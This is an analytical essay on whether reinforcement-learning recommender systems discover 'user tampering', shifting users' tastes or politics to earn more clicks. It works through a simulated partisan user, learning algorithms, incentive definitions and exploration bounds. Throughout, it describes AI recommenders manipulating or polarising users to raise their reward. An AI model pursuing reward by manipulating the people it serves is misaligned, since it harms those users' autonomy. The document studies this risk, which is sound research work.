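# Whether practical learning algorithms discover user-tampering strategies that exist in principle

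## Recommenders as learning agents and the claim that they learn to change users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, news articles, products or posts, to show a user. Traditional methods predict how much the user will like each item and show the items with the highest estimates. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also built recommenders with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Afsar, Crump and Far, 2021) surveys 97 papers on such recommenders, the earliest of which covers a 1997 system that suggested web pages. According to the survey, the approach became practical only when researchers combined it with neural networks, which can handle very large numbers of users and items.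 Reinforcement learning is attractive because it can optimise a user's engagement over weeks or months, whereas traditional methods predict only the next click.

Optimizing for future clicks also raises a worry, because a recommender could get more of them by changing the user. It might show items that get fewer clicks today because they leave the user with tastes or opinions that are easier to serve later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. Public discussion often conflates whether such a strategy exists for a given recommender with whether a real learning algorithm would find it.

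### A session as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made in sequence under uncertainty. *An MDP-based Recommender System* (Shani, Heckerman and Brafman, 2005), an early application to recommendation, defines the model by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. A simulated session from Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrates each of these.

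A news app shows a user 30 recommendations, one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. This left-leaning user, the "partisan user", clicks a left-wing item with probability 0.4 and any other item with probability 0.1.

The *action* at each step is the choice of source. The *reward* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The *state* is the recommender's record, which here consists of six counts, the number of items shown from each source and the number of those the user clicked. Suppose that after ten recommendations, the recommender has shown four left-wing items with two clicked, three centrist items with none clicked, and three right-wing items with one clicked. If it now shows a left-wing item, the left-wing counts become five shown and three clicked with probability 0.4, or five shown and two clicked with probability 0.6. The *transition function* gives these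 probabilities for every state and action.

The record leaves out the user's actual tastes, beliefs and habits, which together make up the *user state*. The recommender never directly observes this state, which can change during the session. Kasirzadeh and Evans include one such change, a deliberately crude version of findings from research on social media. Each item from the opposing side tends to make the user more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

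A *policy* is the rule the recommender uses to pick the next item, based on what it has recorded. The *discount factor*, written γ, weights rewards that arrive at different times so that they can be added up and policies compared. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power k. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ at 0.999, so a click on the thirtieth item counts about 97% as much as a click on the first. With γ at 0, only the current step counts, and the learner is *myopic*. The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards the learner counts, and it grows with γ. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards if the recommender follows the policy. A value function can also be defined for a state and an action together, written Q(s, a), which is the expected total if the recommender takes action a in state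 s and follows the policy after that.

Under these definitions, tampering can increase total clicks. If the partisan user's leaning were already known, a recommender could show 30 left-wing items for an expected 12 clicks. Suppose instead that eight right-wing items at the start of the session raise the user's click probability to the ceiling of 0.75. Those eight yield 0.8 clicks, 2.4 fewer than left-wing items would have. The remaining 22 items are left-wing and yield 16.5 clicks, bringing the total to 17.3. The strategy would break even if the eight items raised the click probability only to about 0.51.

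The result depends on the discount factor as much as on the user. With γ at 0.9, the honest policy is worth 3.83 discounted clicks and the eight-item strategy 3.48, even though the user responds exactly as before. A myopic learner counts only the immediate reward, which is 0.1 for a right-wing item and 0.4 for a left-wing one, so it favours the left-wing item.

### What the learners do and what they need

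A decision process determines which policy is best, but not how a program finds it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, notes that reinforcement learning algorithms update either a representation of the value of states and actions or a direct representation of the policy. Q-learning and deep Q-networks do the first, and policy-gradient methods do the second. Many recommenders use click predictors and bandits, which are simpler than any of these.

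A click predictor estimates the probability of a click from a user's history and an item's features, then shows the item with the highest estimate. A *bandit* algorithm does nearly the same, but sometimes shows an item with a lower or less certain estimate to learn more about it, which is called *exploration*. Afsar and colleagues distinguish bandits from full reinforcement learning by noting that the bandit model does not let actions affect the state of the environment, so each recommendation is a separate problem. With the partisan user, a bandit would try all three sources, find that left-wing items do best, and then mostly show those. To improve, it needs a record of clicks and non-clicks on a reasonable variety of items, but it doesn't use their order. It therefore cannot represent the fact that a right-wing item at step three made a left-wing click at step twenty more likely.

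*Q-learning* does have such a place. In its simplest form it is a *tabular* learner, which stores a separate value Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each recommendation it makes one correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. In an example with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, the recommender shows the partisan user a right-wing item and gets no click. If the table held 6.0 for that choice and the best entry in the next state is 7.0, the new entry is about 6.1. The item's estimated value rises because of the state it led to, even though it earned no reward, and this is how Q-learning could come to favour tampering.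 The process is slow because each update passes value back by a single step, so the extra clicks late in a session affect the entries for its opening only after many sessions.

Q-learning's table is guaranteed to converge on the values of the optimal policy if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. These conditions are demanding because the table grows quickly. With the six counts as the state, three sources and 30 steps already require about 4.9 million entries, and a catalogue of a million videos makes the method infeasible.

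A *deep Q-network* replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of each action from a description of the state. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between its estimate and the same target as before, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). Because states share weights, experience with one user alters the estimates for similar users, which makes a *deep learner* usable on a large platform. To keep training steadier, the learner stores past transitions in a replay memory and trains on samples from it, and it computes its targets with a second copy of the network that it holds fixed for a while. A deep Q-network can therefore learn from old data, including data that a different policy produced, provided that the data contain the relevant sequences of actions and the network generalises from them in the right way. It no longer has the convergence guarantee, and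 Afsar and colleagues warn that learning can become unstable or diverge when function approximation, estimates built on other estimates and data from another policy are combined.

*Policy-gradient* methods need no table of values to choose an action. The policy itself is a network with weights w, which gives each action a probability, and training changes those probabilities directly. The oldest version, REINFORCE, plays a session to the end and then makes a correction for every step t:

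w ← w + α × γᵗ × G × ∇ log π(a | s, w)

G is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the session. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. High returns therefore strengthen the actions that came before them, whether or not those actions caused them. The signal is noisy: showing the partisan user 30 left-wing items yields 12 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, while swapping one of them for a right-wing item immediately lowers the expected clicks by only 0.3. Practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, the expected return, from G. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used successor, also removes the gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction away from its old value in a single round. Both methods can strengthen only actions taken by the current policy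 or one close to it, and they need a steady supply of sessions from such a policy, enough for the noise to average out.

### Russell's claim

The best-known statement of this worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He writes that content-selection algorithms on social media are typically designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. According to Russell, the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like, because a more predictable user can be fed items that he or she is likely to click. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense. In his account the algorithm, "like any rational entity", learns how to modify the user's mind to raise its own reward, and he lists the resurgence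 of fascism among the consequences. Russell has often repeated the argument. In his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's *Social media*, he said that such algorithms were already more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

A predictable user benefits the recommender only if it can reliably find items that the user is likely to click. A user who never clicks anything is perfectly predictable but produces no reward. Extremity therefore helps only to the extent that it makes such items easier to find reliably, as it does by construction for the partisan user.

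The passage contains two claims. The first is that at least one policy open to the recommender changes the user's state and earns more reward than any policy that leaves it alone. This claim is about users, items, rewards and discount factors, and one could establish it without training anything. The second is that existing algorithms found such a policy, which is a historical claim about particular learners and the data they had. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 blog post that quotes Russell's passage at length, accepts the first claim but not the second.

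Even the first claim is open to doubt, because Russell's argument assumes a learner that maximizes total clicks over time. If click-through instead means the probability of a click on the item now on the screen, the objective is myopic, and the arithmetic for the partisan user shows that tampering lowers a myopic learner's reward.

Changes in users are weak evidence for the second claim, that recommenders learn to change users. Even if a platform's recommendations have made people more extreme, a plain click predictor could have produced this. If extreme items attract clicks today, the predictor shows them today. Any resulting change in the audience is *incidental drift*, meaning that the recommender would have chosen the same items if they changed nobody. The harm may be just as great, but the system has not learned to change users, and the length of its horizon is irrelevant. Russell claims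 that the algorithm learned to produce the change in the user.

Kasirzadeh and Evans, who take their concern from Russell, state that the possibility of learning to tamper is necessary but not sufficient for a recommender to do it. They therefore chose their algorithm to test whether a learner would tamper when tampering was the best policy available. They used Q-learning without a neural network because of its convergence guarantee. Deep Q-learning is closer to what industry uses, but they rejected it because it might have settled on a good, harmless policy even when a better one that involved tampering was available.

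Comparing two finished policies, 17.3 clicks against 12, shows that a tampering strategy would get more clicks, but a learning algorithm doesn't start with that comparison. It starts with a *base policy*, the one in place before training, and adjusts it using data from the sessions it has been trained on. To learn the tampering strategy for the partisan user, it needs sessions in which a left-wing reader was shown a run of right-wing items, which a sensible base policy would almost never produce. The change in the reader must also be detectable from the recorded clicks alone. If a neural network replaces the table, it must connect the early losses with the later gains across millions of users who differ in other ways. The question is when a practical learning algorithm overcomes these obstacles, and how often recommenders in actual use have done so.

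## What it means for a strategy to exist, to be learnable and to be learned

A strategy of changing users can produce more clicks even if a recommender's learning algorithm could never find it, and an algorithm that could find it may still fail to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) has a term for each situation. The paper studies learners that change the data they later receive, for instance by altering what readers like to click on or by driving some readers away.

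In their terminology, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

A machine learning model would score better if it had memorised the test data, so it has an incentive to memorise it. Developers keep the test data out of training, which hides the incentive without removing it. Making a recommender myopic similarly hides the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner may still change people's preferences incidentally even when the incentive is hidden, and that having no incentive to change them does not give it an incentive to preserve them.

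A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity or data, because of chance, or because another incentive, such as predicting clicks better, is stronger. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds convergence to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. In that case, whether the incentive counts as "revealed" depends on what "enough training" means. Suppose a learner settles on left-wing items for left-wing readers and never tries anything else. The incentive is not revealed if "enough training" means more of the sessions that this learner would itself generate, but it is revealed, and merely not pursued, if the phrase means whatever data the learner would need. The first reading is more useful for judging a recommender in operation, since nobody supplies the ideal data.

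Kasirzadeh and Evans use two terms, whereas Krueger and his co-authors use three. They call tampering "learnable" for a recommender (Definition 1) if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user state, meaning that it can affect the state and can raise its expected reward by doing so. They say that the recommender "exploits" tampering (Definition 2) if, in at least one state, its policy recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

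Definition 1 rests on a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes represent decisions, facts about the environment and rewards, and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that such a diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable, a reason to influence it as a means to reward, exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a reward. In the diagram for recommenders, one such path runs from a recommendation to the user state at the next step, then to the record of how the user responds to the following item, and then to the reward. The user state has its own node because users with identical records can be in different states. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests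 her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

Despite its name, "learnable" corresponds to *present*, not *revealed*. Definition 1 depends on users, recommendations and rewards, but not on how the recommender explores or how it stores what it has learned. "Exploits" corresponds to *pursued*. *Revealed* has no counterpart. Instead, Kasirzadeh and Evans expect that if the goal is attainable, an advanced reinforcement learner would probably learn to exploit it. They caution that learnability is not sufficient, but a reader who takes "learnable" literally will still think the diagram settles a question about algorithms that it does not address.

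The diagram may also miss incentives that are present. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. No path then runs through the user's changed opinions, so the diagram shows no incentive to change them. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this depends on how the model was made. If developers trained it on past clicks, as is common, its predictions already include the effect of content on people, and the recommender's policy will vary with that effect. Everitt and colleagues had required that the model predict the clicks of the original, unchanged user, but the diagram is the same whether or not the model meets that requirement.

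### When tampering pays for the partisan user

We can calculate when the incentive is present for the partisan user. Suppose this user initially clicks on left-wing items with probability 0.4 and on other items with probability 0.1. Each right-wing item multiplies the first probability by a polarisation factor p, up to the ceiling of 0.75, and leaves the second unchanged. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, p varies at random around an average above 1, but here it is fixed to keep the arithmetic exact. Suppose also that the recommender has already identified the user's leaning and that its objective is the undiscounted sum of clicks.

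Right-wing items help only the left-wing items that come after them, so a recommender that uses any should put them first. If it shows n right-wing items and then 30 − n left-wing ones, the expected number of clicks is

0.1n + (30 − n) × min(0.75, 0.4pⁿ)

Always showing left-wing items gives 12 clicks. With p = 1.1, the seventh right-wing item takes the reader to the ceiling, since 0.4 × 1.1⁷ is about 0.78. Those seven items produce 0.7 clicks and the 23 left-wing items that follow produce 17.25, a total of 17.95. Seven is the best number, since showing six right-wing items gives 17.61 and showing eight gives 17.30.

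To find the smallest p at which tampering pays, consider a single right-wing item at the start. It costs 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks at once and raises the click probability of each of the remaining 29 items by 0.4(p − 1). It therefore pays if

29 × 0.4 × (p − 1) > 0.3

which means that p must exceed 1 + 0.3/11.6, or about 1.026. Longer runs need a stronger effect, because each further item leaves fewer steps in which to recover the cost. A run of n items beats 12 clicks only if p exceeds the nth root of (12 − 0.1n) / (0.4 × (30 − n)), which is 1.0264 for two items and 1.0298 for seven. If one item does not pay, no number of them will.

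| Polarisation factor p | Best number of right-wing items | Expected clicks | Gain over always left-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0 | 12.00 | 0 |
| 1.03 | 4 | 12.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.05 | 12 | 14.13 | 2.13 |
| 1.10 | 7 | 17.95 | 5.95 |
| 1.20 | 4 | 19.90 | 7.90 |

At p = 1.02, there is an instrumental control incentive to tamper, but no incentive in Krueger's sense. Showing one right-wing item at the start adds about 0.23 clicks later in the session but loses 0.3, so tampering reduces total clicks. The path in the diagram is still there, and so is the instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues' formal test is whether the recommender's influence on the user would matter if the recommender could choose that influence separately from everything else its choice affects. Here it would, because making the user more partisan without losing any clicks would improve performance. An incentive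 in Krueger's sense is present only if the behaviour improves performance after subtracting any losses it causes, and this is what it means for a tampering strategy to exist.

The longer the session, the lower the threshold that p must exceed for a tampering strategy to exist. For a session of H recommendations the threshold is 1 + 0.75/(H − 1), which is 1.083 for ten recommendations and 1.0025 for 300, provided that the effect on the reader lasts. Ruling out tampering strategies requires checking all of them, because a single successful one proves that they exist. With γ at 0.9 and p at 1.1, for example, the eight-item strategy loses to the honest policy, but a strategy with five right-wing items is worth 3.94 discounted clicks, slightly more than the honest policy's 3.83. Discounting at that rate raises the threshold to about 1.087, so tampering is still profitable for this reader.

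The strategy can still be hard to learn. At p = 1.03, the best tampering policy gains a tenth of a click per session, far less than the chance variation between sessions.

### Telling a learned strategy from incidental drift

Definition 2 gives the right answer for the partisan user. The best policy opens with right-wing items when p = 1.1, but with left-wing items when p = 1, where recommendations don't change users. If the trained recommender's opening differs in the same way between the two settings, it has learned to tamper. The comparison also avoids counting losses incurred for other reasons as tampering. For example, a recommender that doesn't yet have an estimate of the user's leaning might show a few right-wing items to get one, but it would do so in both settings.

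The definition works less well for finished policies from real training runs. Two policies satisfy it if they differ in a single state, and the record of six counts can take about 1.6 million values before the last recommendation. A learner will almost never see some of these records, such as the one in which the reader has seen 29 right-wing items and clicked on all of them. Its choice there is arbitrary, yet a difference in that choice alone would count as exploitation. A more sensible measure would weight states by how often they occur and compare how far each policy moves the reader. When p is 1.1, the tampering policy moves the partisan user from 0.4 to 0.75, while the policy from the world without influence leaves them at 0.4.

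Training is also random. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention small natural variations between the policies they got by retraining, and any variation makes two policies differ in some state. Comparing one run from each world would therefore detect "exploitation" almost every time, even if the two worlds were identical. A fair comparison needs many runs in each world to test whether tampering occurs more often where it increases reward. Krueger's definition of a revealed incentive includes this requirement in the phrase "at higher than chance levels".

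Setting γ to zero does not by itself guarantee that an incentive stays hidden from the learner, and runs can differ in whether they find it. Krueger and colleagues trained Q-learning with γ = 0 on a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A myopic learner should never cooperate, and from an ordinary start theirs never learned to. But from a specially chosen start, 10 of 30 runs came to cooperate most of the time. The learner could not observe the state its last action had left behind, and it usually repeated that action. Most of its cooperation therefore followed earlier cooperation, when rewards were higher, and it credited the current action with a gain that the previous one had produced.

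Some influence is welcome. A recommender might show a user an introduction to astronomy instead of a video they would probably click on, because some users go on to watch a whole series. Definition 2 counts this as exploitation, because training would not have favoured the introduction if it had no effect on later interests. Carroll and colleagues note that software for choosing the order of mathematics exercises would be useless if it did not pursue its incentive to change what students believe. One could try to exclude such cases by separating information from preferences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* does this when it says that introducing someone to a new channel doesn't change what they want. In a comment on the post, Ozzie Gooen replied that the line between the two is thin.

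When asking what algorithms discover, it is better not to separate harmful influence from harmless influence, because whether a strategy harms people does not make it easier or harder to find. The astronomy strategy and the polarising strategy both incur a loss now to get more clicks from the user later, and a learner needs the same kind of data and the same horizon to find either. If a recommender has learned to cultivate harmless interests, that is evidence that it could learn to polarise.

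The most important test case for Definition 2 is a myopic learner that radicalises its users. If extreme items get more clicks from the start, the definition correctly classifies the result as incidental drift, however radical the users become.

Suppose instead that a user starts with a 0.45 probability of clicking on a moderate item and 0.4 on an extreme one, and that each extreme item increases the user's taste for more. While exploring, the learner happens to show the user two extreme items, which raise the probability of a click on the next one to 0.5. The learner then switches to extreme items and keeps showing them. If the items had no influence on the user's taste, the learner would have gone back to moderate ones. Because the two policies differ, this counts as exploitation under Definition 2, even though the learner changed the user's taste by accident and never gave up a click now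 to get more later.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that handles this case better. On its simplest definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

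If the partisan user were certain to reach 0.75 whatever the recommender showed, the recommender would have no reason to show right-wing items, and 30 left-wing items would yield 22.5 clicks. By this test the polarisation is intended, though this does not imply that the recommender is aware of it. The myopic learner would still choose whichever item was more likely to get a click now, even if its users were certain to become radical anyway. Their radicalisation is therefore a side effect, including in the version with two stray items.

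Such a test needs something that can respond to the changed circumstances, and a finished recommender usually can't. Its weights are fixed, so it will keep showing right-wing items to a reader who no longer needs them. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat, which does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. For most reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues therefore regard the training process, rather than the trained policy, as the agent. To find out what a recommender learned to do, one has to ask what training would have produced under other conditions.

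A commenter called reallyeli raised this question in May 2021, in the discussion of *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Another commenter, SamClarke, had doubted that current models could be said to do anything intentionally. Setting intention aside, reallyeli asked whether training would have selected a model that showed less extreme political content if extreme content did not make people's views more predictable. reallyeli guessed that training would have selected the same model, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If that is right, Russell's explanation is wrong even if his description of the effects on users is accurate.

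The guess is hard to check on a real platform, where nobody can switch off the influence of content on people and retrain the recommender. In a simulation, setting p to 1 removes that influence. Earlier in the thread, reallyeli had also suggested offering an algorithm a choice between an item that is likely to get a click and a less clickable item that polarises the people who click on it. The partisan user presents nearly this choice at every step, except that right-wing items polarise the reader with or without a click. A recommender that picks the less popular item early on may be tampering, exploring or making a mistake, and a second set of training runs with p = 1 helps distinguish these explanations.

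A branch of learning theory provides a mathematical version of the distinction. Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues introduced it in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which concerns models whose predictions affect the data they are later judged on. Write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model θ, and L(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

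L(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ L(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ

and *performatively optimal* if

L(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ L(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

Stability and optimality differ only in the data used to judge alternative models. A stable model is the best fit to the population it has produced. Optimality also takes into account whether a model makes its population easier to predict, which is the effect a tampering strategy exploits.

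Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that *no-regret* algorithms, whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, reach stability however people respond to predictions. This large class includes common forms of gradient descent and repeated retraining. The guarantee applies to an even mixture of all the models deployed along the way, since a single stable model may not exist.

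The partisan user shows why comparisons in hindsight work against tampering. The session with seven right-wing items followed by 23 left-wing ones gets 17.95 clicks, of which the right-wing items get 0.7. If the reader's click probabilities at each step are held fixed, left-wing items in the first seven places would have got about 3.8 clicks, so showing only left-wing items seems to get 21.0 in total. It would really have got 12, because the right-wing items made the reader so responsive. A learner that corrects itself using this comparison will therefore move away from right-wing items.

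The theorem is therefore a reason to expect drift, rather than learned tampering, from click predictors retrained on recent data. It does not guarantee that users stay the same, because a stable model may have changed them thoroughly and now fit what they have become. It also does not rule out learned tampering by Q-learning with a long horizon, because the updates credit each item with the value of the state it leads to.

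## Exploration: whether the learner ever tries the strategy

Q-learning can credit a right-wing item with clicks that arrive twenty steps later, but only if it has shown the item and recorded what followed. It is guaranteed to converge only if it keeps trying every action in every state, which is impossible when the state space is large. According to the survey *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), deep learners rely on rules of thumb instead, often choosing some actions at random. Such a learner can therefore discover a tampering strategy only if its random choices carry out enough of the strategy for the benefit to show.

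### The worst case

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives bounds on how long the search for an optimal policy can take. It considers problems with T steps, A actions at each step and no randomness in how the state changes, and counts the steps an algorithm needs before it has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. Some algorithm can solve every such problem within T × ⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ steps, but for any algorithm there is a problem that takes at least T × (⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1) steps. The worst case is therefore of order T·Aᵀ, which is exponential in the length of the session.

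The proof uses a problem that works like a combination lock, where only one sequence of actions earns a reward. A failed attempt rules out only that sequence, so even a cleverer algorithm can do no better than trying sequences one by one. There are Aᵀ sequences, each T steps long, and the learner must try about half of them for an even chance of success.

If a session has 30 recommendations, each from one of three sources, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible sessions. If users behaved like locks of this kind, a recommender would need to make about 3 × 10¹⁵ recommendations to find the right sequence.

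### The effective horizon

Deep learners regularly solve problems that look infeasible under the worst-case bound on training steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, that bound is about 10²⁵. Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO and a deep Q-network each solved it in fewer than 1.5 million training steps.

To explain the difference, they wrote an algorithm simple enough to analyse, called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It explores at random, as deep learners do, and builds its solution one action at a time:

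1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions. If k is 1, these are just the A single actions.
2. For each sequence, play m sessions that begin with it and then continue at random to the end.
3. Average the total reward over those m sessions. This estimates the value of the sequence under the random policy.
4. Pick the sequence with the highest average and fix its first action for good.
5. Move to the next step and repeat, starting every session with the actions fixed so far.

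GORP runs T rounds, tries Aᵏ sequences in each, and plays m sessions of T steps per sequence. This takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps, or T² × A^(k + log_A m). The *effective horizon* H is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. GORP then takes T²·Aᴴ steps, with H in the exponent where the worst-case bound has T.

H is small when a good action noticeably raises the session's average reward even if every later action is random. For the combination lock, H is about as large as T. If every correct action instead earns a point immediately, H hardly depends on T. H is just as small if the learner receives all those points at the end, because GORP's random sessions run to the end and include them. The late reward of a tampering strategy therefore does not by itself make the strategy hard to find.

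Even with the lock, acting greedily on the random policy's values would be optimal. The correct first action has a value of 1/Aᵀ⁻¹, the chance of guessing the rest, and every other action has a value of zero. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds whenever transitions are deterministic, different sequences never lead to the same state, and the only reward is for success at the end. The random policy's value is then the probability of succeeding by luck, so the action with the highest value always leaves success possible. But a learner needs on the order of Aᵀ⁻¹ sessions to see the difference between 1/Aᵀ⁻¹ and zero. The effective horizon accounts for both the direction of this difference and its size.

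Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 benchmark environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of games and 33 small grid worlds. They listed every state of each environment so they could calculate the exact values of the random and best policies. They then trained PPO for five million steps in each environment.

| Acting greedily on the random policy's values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
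|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where one greedy step from random play was enough, and in 29% of the others. The bound based on the effective horizon was also better than the worst-case bound at ranking the environments by how long PPO needed, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.24.

The starting policy also matters. GORP can complete its trial sessions with any policy, not just a random one. In 82 of the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from policies they had trained on human play or on similar environments, and the effective horizon accurately predicted how much this changed the training time.

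These results are only a rough guide to recommenders. Most of the benchmarks are games, which tend to reward progress along the way, and all of them are deterministic. Laidlaw and colleagues left environments with random transitions to later work, and their measure doesn't account for a network's ability to generalise between states. The test is also stricter than it needs to be for studying tampering. PPO fails unless it finds the best possible policy, but a recommender that shows three right-wing items when seven would be best has still learned to tamper.

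### The partisan user from two starting points

Suppose a learner already knows that the partisan user leans left, and is choosing between a right-wing and a left-wing item to open the session. The right-wing item gets 0.3 fewer clicks immediately than the left-wing one, and multiplies the user's later probability of clicking on left-wing items by p. The value of that change depends on what the recommender shows afterwards.

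If it continues at random over the three sources, each later item is right-wing with probability 1/3 and raises the click probability further. On average, the click probability for left-wing items grows by a factor of g = 1 + (p − 1)/3 per step. Summing the extra clicks over the remaining 29 items, and ignoring the ceiling of 0.75 for now, the right-wing opening is better if

0.4 × (g²⁹ − 1) > 0.3

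which requires p to exceed about 1.06. If the recommender instead continues with left-wing items only, p needs to exceed only 1.026, the point at which tampering begins to pay at all. The random policy has a higher threshold because it wastes most of the benefit. It has made the user keener on left-wing items, but it shows one only a third of the time.

For p between these two thresholds, a profitable tampering strategy exists, but a learner would estimate that opening with the right-wing item loses reward if it assumes random play after the opening, and gains reward if it assumes competent play. The competent policy need not be perfect, since the threshold is 1.028 for one that shows left-wing items 90% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two sources.

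The ceiling makes the contrast sharper. It raises the threshold for the random policy only slightly, to about 1.065, but it also limits how many clicks the opening can gain. A random policy will eventually polarise the user anyway. One extra right-wing item only brings each stage forward by about three recommendations, of which one on average is left-wing. The extra clicks therefore cannot exceed 0.35, the full rise in click probability from 0.4 to 0.75. After subtracting the 0.3 clicks lost, the net gain is at most 0.05, however strong the influence.

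At p = 1.1, if the rest of the session is random, the right-wing opening gains 0.04 clicks, and the number of clicks in a session has a standard deviation of about 2.4. A learner then needs more than 20,000 sessions with each opening to detect the difference at two standard errors. If the rest of the session is all left-wing, the gain is 0.86 clicks, the standard deviation is about 2.7, and the learner needs about 80 sessions with each opening.

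GORP learns different strategies from the two starting points, even with unlimited data. With k = 1 and random continuations, it shows one right-wing item and then left-wing items for the rest of the session. A second right-wing item would lose 0.34 clicks, because the user has become more likely to click on left-wing items, and would gain only 0.31. This strategy yields 12.86 clicks, slightly more than the honest strategy's 12. With left-wing continuations, GORP shows seven right-wing items in a row and then no more, which is the best available strategy and yields 17.95 clicks. With about 100 sessions per candidate item, it gets all 30 choices right more often than not. That corresponds to an effective horizon of about five and 9,000 sessions in total.

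A competent base policy therefore makes gradual tampering easier to find, even though a recommender that already serves its users well may seem to have little reason to stray. If a stray item makes a user more partisan, a competent recommender will then choose items that suit the user's new preferences, and the resulting clicks show how much reward a more partisan user brings.

A recommender that always shows left-wing items to left-leaning users never opens a session with anything else, so it needs a little exploration to try the strategy. If 1% of sessions open with a right-wing item, the learner sees 80 such openings in 8,000 sessions. At p = 1.1, it can also learn from stray right-wing items later in the session, because showing a single right-wing item anywhere in the first 22 positions gains enough later reward to make up for the immediate loss.

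A learner that starts from random play can reach the same strategy in two stages. At first, right-wing items look bad in nearly every position, so training shifts the policy towards left-wing ones. By the time the left-wing share reaches 60%, with the other sources at 20% each, opening with a right-wing item is already worth half a click more than opening with a left-wing one. The learner then moves back towards right-wing openings, unless it has stopped exploring them.

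### Influence that needs seven items in a row

All of this depends on gradual influence, in which every right-wing item has some effect of its own, as it does on Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users. Suppose instead that the first six right-wing items in a row do nothing, and the seventh raises the user's click probability from 0.4 straight to 0.75. The best strategy is still the one for gradual influence at p = 1.1, which shows seven right-wing items and then 23 left-wing ones, and it still yields 17.95 clicks. The incentive to tamper is therefore just as large, but a learner that tries a single right-wing item now sees no change in the user's click probability.

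| Policy for the rest of the session | Gain from one right-wing opening, gradual influence | Gain from one right-wing opening, threshold at seven |
|---|---|---|
| Random over three sources | +0.04 | −0.30 |
| Always left-wing | +0.86 | −0.30 |

With the threshold, a competent base policy no longer helps. The first, second and third right-wing items each lose 0.3 clicks. GORP would have to look ahead seven steps, comparing 2,187 sequences in each round instead of three. A learner that explores one item at a time has to produce the whole run of right-wing items by chance.

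If a recommender picks each item at random from three sources, the probability that a session opens with seven right-wing items is (1/3)⁷, or 1 in 2,187. A simulation can run that many sessions quickly. Real catalogues are much larger, and opposing items may be a small part of them. If 1% of the catalogue is opposing and the recommender picks at random, the probability is 0.01⁷, or 10⁻¹⁴. On a platform with a billion sessions a day, such an opening would occur about once every 270 years. The probability is the same for a recommender with only three sources that shows right-wing items 1% of the time.

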